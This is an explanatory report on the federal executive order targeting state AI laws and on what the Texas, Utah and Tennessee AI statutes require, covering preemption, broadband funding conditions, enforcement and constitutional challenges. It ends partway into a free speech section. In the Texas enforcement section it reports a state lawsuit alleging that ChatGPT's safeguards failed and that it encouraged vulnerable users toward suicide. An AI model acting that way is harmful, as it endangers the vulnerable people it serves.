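# Texas, Utah and Tennessee AI Laws and the Federal Campaign Against State AI Regulation

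## How the federal government set out to challenge state AI laws

Most U.S. rules written specifically for artificial intelligence come from the states. Congress has not passed a general AI law, while state legislatures enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState cited in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

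Trump's fellow Republicans run some of the states with those laws. Texas passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) six months before the order. Utah has required certain businesses since 2024 to disclose that customers are dealing with generative AI, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, protects a person's voice and likeness against unauthorized imitation. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, though with narrower bills than those governors had earlier vetoed or derailed.

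### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute, or by passing rules that leave a state law no room to operate. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it. The president has no general power to preempt state law alone. An executive order announces policy and instructs the president's subordinates. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, concluded that Trump's order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws", and noted that it does not purport to.

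TRAIGA took effect on schedule on January 1, 2026, three weeks after the order was signed, and companies had to obey it. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells who advises companies on AI rules, told S&P that a company complying with a state law should keep complying until a district court issues an injunction.

### What the order requires of each agency

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, assigns seven tasks. Several can make little progress until the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws.

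| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline | Waits for the Commerce list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | No |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish the list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | (is the list) |
| 5(a) | Commerce, through its telecommunications agency | Bar states with onerous laws from some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Yes |
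| 5(b) | All agencies | Review whether other grants can carry similar conditions | None | Only in part |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal AI disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Yes |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | No |
| 8 | White House advisers on AI and on science | Recommend a preemption statute to Congress | None | No |

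Under section 3, the AI Litigation Task Force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the policy in section 2. That one-sentence policy commits the country to "global AI dominance" through a minimally burdensome national framework, so almost any state rule that costs an AI company money could conflict with it. But to win a lawsuit, the government also needs a legal ground. The order suggests two: that the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also covers laws that are "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment. Bullock expected "slim pickings" on preemption in particular, because few federal AI regulations exist and companies could already have sued over any costly state law that conflicted with one.

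Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. She did so in a one-page memo to all Department of Justice employees, titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Attorney General or a designee chairs the Task Force, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. The other members come from the Civil Division and the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General, and the Attorney General can add more. Members consult four White House advisers, including the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, about which state laws warrant a challenge. The memo doesn't name any states or exempt any type of law.

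Section 4 requires Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws but does not define "onerous". At a minimum, the department must identify laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It must also say which laws it is referring to the Task Force. The Task Force can act without a referral, because Section 3 lets it pursue listed laws "if appropriate" and leaves it free to sue over others.

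Section 4 also allows Commerce to name state laws that promote AI innovation. This could help Texas and Utah, which run regulatory sandboxes that let companies test products for a limited time with some legal requirements relaxed. But Commerce doesn't have to name any such laws, and being named would not give a state a defense in court. The wording also does not prevent the department from commending one part of a statute and calling another part onerous.

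The order mentions only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump said might force AI models to produce false results. A draft that leaked in November 2025 had also criticized California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models. Bullock took the removal of that passage as a small sign of restraint, and called action against SB 53 "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain". The laws that others suggested for the Commerce list also came from Democratic-led states. In February 2026 two Republican members of Congress asked the department to include Colorado's act and New York's RAISE Act, and Thompson thought the likeliest targets were Colorado's law and the Illinois law on biometric data. Texas, Utah and Tennessee can take some comfort from this, but the focus on Democratic-led states is a political choice, and the test in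 section 2 does not distinguish between Republican and Democratic states.

### Broadband money and other grants

Section 5(a) of the order concerns money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, divided the money among 56 states and territories in 2023. In its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), NTIA removed many Biden-era requirements, promising taxpayers the "Benefit of the Bargain". NTIA also withdrew its approval for everything states had planned to buy except networks.

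About $21 billion is "non-deployment" money, the amount left after construction costs. States hoped to spend it on things like faster permitting, cybersecurity, telehealth and cheaper subscriptions. Under the order, states with laws on the Commerce list are to lose access to it "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order does not threaten the money for building networks. According to S&P, state lawmakers estimated that Texas and North Carolina each had over $1 billion at stake and that most states had hundreds of millions. S&P gave no separate figures for Utah or Tennessee.

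Bullock considered section 5 the provision most likely to change what states do. He cited Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry's argument from earlier in 2025 that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD funds, while California and New York can afford to forgo them and keep enforcing their laws. If they are right, the condition puts the most pressure on states that vote for the president who imposed it, where politicians also have more reason to avoid a quarrel with the White House.

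Cochrane and Fitzhenry were writing about an attempt in Congress to use the same program against state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to add a moratorium on such laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. Its final drafts would have put BEAD money at risk only in states that accepted a share of $500 million in new funds. The order applies to money that NTIA had already allocated, without a vote in Congress.

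It is unclear whether NTIA can lawfully withhold the money. Congress set the formula for dividing it and did not authorize the agency to hold it back over unrelated policies. The order tries to connect AI laws to the funding by requiring NTIA to explain how a patchwork of such laws threatens broadband projects. Bullock found this argument hard to take seriously because a transparency rule for AI developers hardly affects anyone's ability to lay cable. States also have a precedent from November 2025, when a federal district court in Rhode Island struck down Department of Transportation grant conditions that required recipients to cooperate with immigration enforcement. The court held that the conditions exceeded the department's statutory authority, were arbitrary and capricious, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

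States would find it harder to win a case over BEAD. Its statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts usually review whether agencies acted arbitrarily. In suits brought under the BEAD statute, judges can overturn a decision essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might instead argue that NTIA had acted outside the statute altogether, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Even a state that won could wait years for its money.

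Section 5(b) is broader and vaguer. Every agency must consider whether it can make discretionary grants conditional on a state not enacting a conflicting AI law. If the state already has one, the agency can ask for a binding promise not to enforce it while the grant runs. This applies even to laws that Commerce has not listed. According to Bullock, more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year is discretionary. But how freely an agency can attach new conditions depends on the statute behind each grant.

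### The disclosure standard and the recommendation to Congress

Section 6 directs the FCC to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC probably lacks the power to adopt such a standard, and the order cites no statute that grants it. The Communications Act lets the agency regulate telecommunications services, which AI is not, and Bullock found that specialists agreed almost unanimously on this point. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, judged it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed. The FTC statement under section 7 has a firmer legal basis in the federal ban on deceptive business practices, but a policy statement generally cannot preempt a state law by itself.

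Section 8 requires a recommendation that Congress, the one body that can preempt state AI laws broadly, establish a uniform federal framework. Under subsection (b), the recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. A fourth item exempts other topics "as shall be determined".

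These exceptions apply only to the bill that the White House would send to Congress. S&P wrote that the order "carves out child safety from preemption", but that is true only of the bill. Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain none of these exceptions, so the Task Force may sue over a child safety law, Commerce may list it, and NTIA may then deny the state its money. They may do the same with a state's rules on its own agencies.

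Some commentators on the right called this a theoretical worry because federal officials would leave child safety laws alone whether or not the order told them to. They may be right about the politics. The leaked draft did not mention children, and the White House evidently added the exception because child safety has strong support in both parties. Bullock answered that "child safety" has no clear boundary. Legislators could recast many of the laws the administration most dislikes as protections for children, and officials who had promised to spare the whole category might then have to spare those too. For a Republican legislator drafting a chatbot bill, section 8(b) is a useful sign of what the White House prefers, but it offers no legal protection.

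### What the agencies delivered

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. In late April 2026, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that the Commerce list, the BEAD notice and the FTC statement, all due on March 11, had been neither finished nor publicly announced. The White House did send Congress its legislative recommendation, a four-page set of priorities, in March. The Task Force went to court in April, when the Justice Department joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law. The FTC did not produce a proposed statement until the summer. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) noted that the statement singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed.

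Some wikis and newsletters say that Commerce published its list on March 11, the date it was due. But Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) on June 22, said that Commerce had yet to publish either the list or the BEAD notice and that the delay had left the FCC "in limbo". His is the last direct report on the list. No official announcement or major news report of its release has surfaced since, and broadband news from the following months is consistent with its absence. As of early December 2026, Commerce has most likely not published the list, but this is an inference. If so, no Texas, Utah or Tennessee law carries the official label "onerous", and the FCC's 90 days have not begun.

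All states have faced delays in getting the broadband money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee in February that the administration would spend the non-deployment funds "according to the statute". When asked how the AI order fitted with that statute, he said he was not "sufficiently familiar to answer". In March, Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported delays to the spending rules and to the decision on which states might be ineligible. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, then promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

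NTIA gave a partial answer in September. It opened a new round of bidding to connect locations that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses of the money to a later update (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to hear how they could use all of their funds (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). One of them had no AI law, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay has to do with AI.

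### The Justice Department's second task force

On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. The name comes from an order Trump signed in September that made "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, an official in the Deputy Attorney General's office, lead the task force, which coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI. It is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

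The new group absorbs the AI Litigation Task Force under an internal memo that Attorney General Todd Blanche, Bondi's successor, signed on October 13, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on an account in Nextgov. The leadership partly carries over, since the January memo had already made the Associate Attorney General vice chair of the older unit. Trump's order called for a body whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, but that work now belongs to a group that also pursues foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. The department's announcement, relayed in *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (J News Network, 2026), focuses on those targets and does not mention state AI laws. Suits against states may get less attention as a result, but the department has kept the power to bring them.

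## What the Texas, Utah and Tennessee laws require

None of the three laws, TRAIGA, the Utah AI Policy Act and the ELVIS Act, requires developers to test a model for dangers before releasing it. Texas legislators first considered a much stricter draft, which helps explain parts of TRAIGA.

### How the Texas bill shrank

*H.B. No. 1709*, which State Representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed in December 2024, would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that play a substantial part in decisions about a person's job, housing, insurance, health care or similar matters. Developers and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use) would have had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination. Developers would have had to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits and training data. Deployers would have had to assess the system's impact every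 year and tell consumers which factors the system used. Consumers could have appealed harmful decisions. Fortune (2025) called the compliance obligations "heavy" and said a "furious battle" was brewing.

Free-market and libertarian groups attacked the bill, and in March 2025 its sponsor replaced it with House Bill 149 (Pluribus News, *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*). *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) attributes the retreat to industry pushback and the Trump administration's pro-innovation stance. If so, the administration influenced the Texas law well before the December order. The new bill dropped the high-risk category, the reports, the yearly assessments and the right to appeal. As introduced, it also barred AI systems from censoring political views, but the final act omits that ban.

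The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) first passed the House 146 to 3 and passed the Senate 31 to 0. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, 2025, while Congress was still debating a moratorium on state AI laws. In a message filed with the bill, he wrote that if federal law ended up prohibiting state enforcement, he would tell agencies to "take action necessary to ensure federal funding will not be compromised". The December order does not meet that condition, but the message suggests that Abbott would give up enforcement before he gave up federal money.

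The final act is broader than the draft in one way. H.B. 1709 exempted small businesses and some developers of open-source systems. TRAIGA covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. It also overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI.

### What TRAIGA bans

The bans are now in chapter 552 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. Nearly all of them depend on the developer's or deployer's intent, whereas those in the first draft often depended on what a system did or could do.

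| Banned use | Who must obey | Intent or purpose under TRAIGA | Test in the first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | Intentionally aiming to encourage it | Manipulation with the aim or effect of distorting behavior, causing significant harm |
| Violating constitutional rights | Everyone | This is the sole intent | No such ban |
| Unlawful discrimination | Everyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination |
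| Child sexual abuse images and unlawful sexual deepfakes | Everyone | This is the sole intent | System is capable of producing them |
| Sexual text chats in which the AI poses as a child | Everyone | Intentionally developing or distributing such a system | No separate ban |
| Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment or violates rights | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score | Applied to everyone |
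| Identifying people from biometric data or scraped images without consent, where gathering them violates a right | Government bodies | Purpose of identifying a specific person | Applied to everyone, with different wording |

The "sole intent" requirement matters a great deal to companies that make general-purpose models. Many image generators can produce an illegal deepfake if their safeguards fail, so the first draft could have covered them. Under TRAIGA, the state must show that the developer had no other aim. The ban therefore applies mainly to "nudify" apps and similar products, and even their makers might claim a second purpose.

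Government agencies must also tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, even if it is obvious. The notice must be clear and in plain language, though an agency can put it behind a link. Private companies have no such general duty, but health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment. Except in emergencies, they must do so no later than the day the treatment begins. The bans on social scoring and biometric identification do not cover public universities or hospital districts.

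TRAIGA also amended an older Texas law on biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and face geometry. A company can no longer treat a photo on the internet as consent to capture someone's face geometry, unless that person posted it. But the amendment exempts the training of AI models, as long as nobody uses the system to identify specific individuals. This exemption is valuable to developers because violating the older law can be costly. Texas obtained a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta under it in 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

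### An example: the hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen job applications. The tool passes 60 of every 100 men to an interview, but only 35 of every 100 women. It learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with career gaps, and nobody at the developer or the employer wanted to reject women. Lawyers call this disparate impact, which means a worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

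The Texas attorney general would probably lose a TRAIGA case on these facts. The act bans developing or deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and states that disparate impact alone is not enough to demonstrate intent. The gap between men and women could still be used alongside other evidence, such as a manager's email asking for fewer women. The outcome is less clear if the employer discovers the gap and keeps using the tool. Knowing about an outcome is different from wanting it, but Driscoll points out that the act also requires courts to construe it broadly to protect people. He expects that judges will have to reconcile the two provisions after the first investigation of this kind.

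Colorado's 2024 law, which the state has since repealed, took the opposite approach. It defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so the gap could count as discrimination regardless of intent. Liability would then have depended on whether the developer and the employer had taken reasonable care to prevent it. The employer would have needed a risk management policy and regular impact assessments, and would have had to give rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal. If it learned that the tool had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to notify the state's attorney general. Fines went up to $20,000 per violation. An employer that had met all these requirements might have avoided liability despite the gap.

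The rejected women could still bring a disparate impact claim under federal employment law. In TRAIGA, Texas declined to add a second claim of that kind specifically for AI.

### Investigations, penalties and defenses in Texas

Only the Texas attorney general can sue under TRAIGA, so people harmed by a violation cannot bring their own case under it. If the attorney general wins and recommends further action, a licensing agency can suspend or revoke the violator's license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

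Under TRAIGA, the Texas attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand after a single consumer complaint through the office's website. H.B. 1709 would have required reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. A company that receives a demand, even one with entirely lawful aims, may then have to describe its system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes this as part of a trade-off in which Texas banned only a few intentional harms but expanded its power to investigate.

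Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days, twice as long as in the first draft. There can be no suit if the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise the penalties are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, or for breaking a written promise that the problem is fixed
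- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

The state cannot collect penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. A company is also not liable merely because someone else used its system for a banned purpose, so model developers are not responsible for most misuse by customers.

Another defense covers a company that discovers its own violation through testing, outside feedback or state guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The text protects a company that complies with the NIST framework only if it also found the violation itself, although some summaries treat compliance alone as a complete defense. The text does not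 explicitly require the company to have fixed the violation.

The act gives everyone a presumption that they used reasonable care, although Driscoll writes that companies gain it by following the framework. It is hard to see what the presumption does. In H.B. 1709 it accompanied a duty of reasonable care, but legislators removed that duty from chapter 552 and kept the presumption.

### The Texas sandbox and advisory council

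The Texas Department of Information Resources runs the regulatory sandbox. An approved company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the state licenses it would normally need, and the department can extend the test for good cause. The company must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. TRAIGA's bans still apply during the test, so the sandbox mainly helps developers whose products would need a license, such as those in medicine or finance.

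A seven-member Texas Artificial Intelligence Council is supposed to advise legislators, train public officials and recommend changes to the sandbox. The first draft would have let the council adopt rules on safety and fairness, but the final act forbids it from issuing anything binding.

The council and the sandbox both started slowly. In June 2026 Driscoll found that the council had issued no guidance and the sandbox had announced no participants. That summer Government Technology reported that appointments to the council were still pending, although the department had published a standard notice for agencies that offer AI systems to the public. Funding may be part of the reason, since agencies do not have to carry out new duties under the act unless the legislature has specifically funded them.

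### Texas sues AI companies under older laws

Nobody had been sued or fined under TRAIGA by June 5, 2026, according to Driscoll, and news coverage up to early December shows no case since. In June, the Texas Attorney General's website directed people with AI complaints to the office's privacy form.

Attorney General Ken Paxton has also pursued technology companies under older laws. *Texas AG opens investigation of DeepSeek, testing the power of state law* described his use of privacy law against the Chinese AI company in early 2025, when Texas had no AI statute to use. He continued to rely on older laws after TRAIGA took effect. In May 2026 alone, he sued Netflix, Meta and Discord under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's general ban on misleading consumers.

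In October Paxton brought a far more ambitious case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety, seeks sweeping reforms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing. Paxton's office also blames the chatbot for encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves. TRAIGA bans systems intended to do this, but the suit relies on the deceptive practices law. That choice makes sense for a prosecutor because the law has a lower threshold of proof than TRAIGA's intent standard and did not require Paxton to give OpenAI 60 days to fix the alleged violations. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

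Paxton also wants a court to bar minors from ChatGPT and require OpenAI to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). TRAIGA has no similar requirements. If he won, a general consumer law would impose more on a model developer than the state's AI law does.

Klibanoff notes that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was helping to fund Paxton's Senate campaign, and that Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes made with Musk's chatbot, Grok. Whatever Paxton's motives, how a law with a single enforcer is used depends heavily on who holds the office. In November, voters elected Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, as the next attorney general (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). He could start using TRAIGA, or he could rely on the older laws if he finds them as convenient as Paxton did.

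### Utah: disclosure, with a safe harbor

The Utah AI Policy Act took effect in May 2024. Senate Bill 226 narrowed its disclosure rules in 2025 and created two duties.

A business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must disclose this only if the consumer clearly asks whether they are talking to a human. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors and accountants, must disclose the AI prominently, without being asked, when the interaction is "high-risk". An interaction can be high-risk because it collects sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or because the AI gives personal advice that someone might rely on for an important decision, including medical, legal or financial advice.

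A mortgage broker whose chatbot only gives opening hours would therefore not have to disclose that it is AI until someone asked. If the chatbot advised a customer on which loan to take, the broker would have to make that disclosure from the start.

Under Utah's safe harbor, the state will not take action over a missing disclosure if the AI itself makes clear, at the beginning and throughout the conversation, that it is not human. For most companies, a permanent label on the chat window should be enough. The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the rules and can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A company cannot escape ordinary consumer law by blaming the AI for a false statement.

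Utah's 2024 act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies that want to test a product. An agreement might lower the company's fines or give it time to fix a problem before the state penalizes it. Utah's office negotiates terms for each product, while the Texas sandbox mainly waives licensing rules.

Utah's strictest AI rules are in House Bill 452, a separate 2025 law on mental-health chatbots. It covers generative AI products that hold conversations resembling therapy and that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. The company must tell users that the chatbot is not human before they first use it, after a break of more than seven days, and whenever they ask. It generally cannot sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information, or use the messages to target advertising. Fines are again up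 to $2,500 per violation. A company can gain a defense in certain cases by filing a detailed safety policy with the state and following it.

### Tennessee: a property right in one's voice

Tennessee has protected people's names, photographs and likenesses against unauthorized commercial use since 1984. The ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended that protection to voices. It covers both recordings and simulations, as long as listeners can readily identify the person. The right belongs to every individual and passes to their heirs, although descriptions of the act often focus on musicians, its best-known supporters.

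The act extended liability in two ways. The old law mainly covered advertising and other commercial promotion. Now anyone who publishes or performs a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize it, can be liable even if they are not advertising anything. The obvious example is a user who releases a fake song in a real singer's voice.

The maker of a tool can also be liable if the tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. A website that offers clones of famous singers fits this description well. A general speech model that reads text in many voices probably does not, even if some customers use it to imitate celebrities. Products in between are harder to judge. If a voice-cloning service had mostly lawful customers, such as people cloning their own voices, a court would have to decide what its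 primary function was.

Individuals enforce the right themselves by suing for an injunction, damages and the violator's profits. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on an artist's behalf. No state official decides which of these suits to bring, and the law has no cure period like the one in Texas. Unauthorized use can also be a misdemeanor.

The exceptions cover news, public affairs and sports reporting, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. They also cover fleeting or incidental uses, and portrayals of a real person in a film or similar work unless the work gives the false impression that the person took part. But each exception applies only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use. A comedian who uses AI to imitate a politician's voice should be protected, but may have to make a constitutional argument to show it.

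### How much each law asks of a model developer

TRAIGA does not require a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to other businesses to file, publish or test anything. The company must avoid a short list of prohibited purposes, which few legitimate developers have, and should keep good enough records to answer a demand from the attorney general. Utah's disclosure rules mostly apply to the company's customers, who deal with the public. If the company runs its own chatbot, it can comply by labeling it as AI.

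Tennessee's law could be the most expensive of the three for developers of voice or video tools, because private plaintiffs can sue without warning and claim the profits. It hardly affects developers of text models. In 2026, Utah's legislators considered HB 286, which would have covered the most advanced models and required much more of the largest developers, but the bill failed.

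## Which provisions could be struck down, and on what grounds

The ELVIS Act's liability for makers of voice-cloning tools is probably the provision most open to challenge in the three states, and the best argument against it is free speech. TRAIGA's ban on sexual chatbots that pose as children also has a First Amendment problem. Most other provisions look fairly safe. The December order's two named grounds, interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations, are weak against all three statutes.

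Companies can challenge a state law themselves, usually by suing the official who enforces it. They can ask a court to strike down a whole provision or only to stop the state from applying it to certain conduct. Getting a whole provision struck down is much harder. To do so in a free speech case, the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

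### Burdens on trade between states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts infer from this a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even where Congress has not legislated. A law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses to favor local ones almost always fails. A law that treats both alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had tried to make growers pack their cantaloupes in the state. Bullock points out that the Court distinguished this requirement from safety laws, where it had long accepted local regulation.

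In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected businesses' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control conduct elsewhere. The Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers raised them, even though nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states. Six justices still accepted the *Pike* test in principle, and the Court left room to challenge a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state.

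Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made both kinds of argument against Colorado's 2024 AI act. It complained that the act covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident and might force companies to retrain models used nationwide, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

TRAIGA reaches similarly far because it covers anyone whose product Texans use. But a developer does not need to retrain a model to avoid intending to discriminate, so the burden is small. Utah's disclosure rule requires little more than a line on a chat window, which a company could show only to users in Utah. Neither law's main duties favor local companies.

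The ELVIS Act could impose a larger burden, because a court order might lead a company to withdraw or redesign a voice generator that it sells everywhere. Still, the act treats Tennessee and out-of-state companies alike, and states have protected people's identities from commercial use for decades. To strike it down, judges would have to decide that the burden far outweighed the benefit of this protection, and Bullock expects them to leave that judgment to legislatures. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* is more open to the federal argument, but it also describes *Pike* as a test that often favors states.

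### The FTC's theory of conflict with federal law

Even if Congress has not expressly preempted a state law, a court can find that it conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a theory of this kind. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The argument has three steps:

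1. Consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim for accuracy.
2. A company that steers the system toward some other goal without saying so may deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.
3. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that the FTC admits its statute contains no express preemption clause. Its main example is Colorado's AI act.

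The proposal creates a serious difficulty for the theory because the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do. A company that did this could obey both the state law and Section 5, which would remove the conflict. Bullock raised this point before the FTC published anything. He added that Colorado's original act banned only "unlawful" discrimination and did not appear to require untruthful output. As far as he could tell, the FTC had never used its power over deceptive practices to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

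The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a civil liberties group, objected to the FTC's statement on July 31, arguing that the agency has no authority to preempt state laws and had failed to show how complying with them deceives anyone. In joint comments, a group of state attorneys general also urged the FTC to drop the statement, calling it a mistake to assume that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable (State Attorneys General, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as a proposal in late November.

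Even if courts accepted the theory, it would have little effect on the Texas, Utah or Tennessee laws. TRAIGA's discrimination ban does not require a company to correct accurate results that differ between groups. Utah requires businesses to make truthful disclosures to consumers, which makes deception less likely. The ELVIS Act restricts imitations of real people, many of which are themselves deceptive. The FTC would need a different argument to challenge any of these provisions.

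### Copyright and Section 230 in Tennessee

The ELVIS Act raises two other questions of federal preemption. The first concerns the Copyright Act, which displaces state rights that are equivalent to copyright and cover the same kinds of work. A voice in itself is not a work that can be copyrighted, so in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car commercial that used a sound-alike.

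Claims about an actual recording are weaker. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law barred a singer's publicity claim over a licensed sample of her recording. An AI company could also defend imitations. Under the Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording cannot stop others from making an independent recording that imitates it, so the company could argue that Congress meant to leave imitation free and that Tennessee cannot restrict it. *Midler* suggests that this argument would fail, at least for a clone meant to pass as the real singer, but Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind courts in Tennessee.

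Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most liability for what other people post. It makes an exception for intellectual property law, but courts disagree about whether that includes state rights in a person's likeness. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exception covers only federal intellectual property, while the Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it also covers state publicity rights. A video site sued in Tennessee over a user's fake song would therefore have a reasonable defense. The company whose model generated the voice would have a weaker one, because Section 230 covers only content from someone else and the company helped create the material.

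### Free speech

A state that restricts speech because of its content generally has to show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test is easier to meet for a rule that makes a business disclose facts about its own product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require factual, uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a goal such as preventing deception and are not unduly burdensome.

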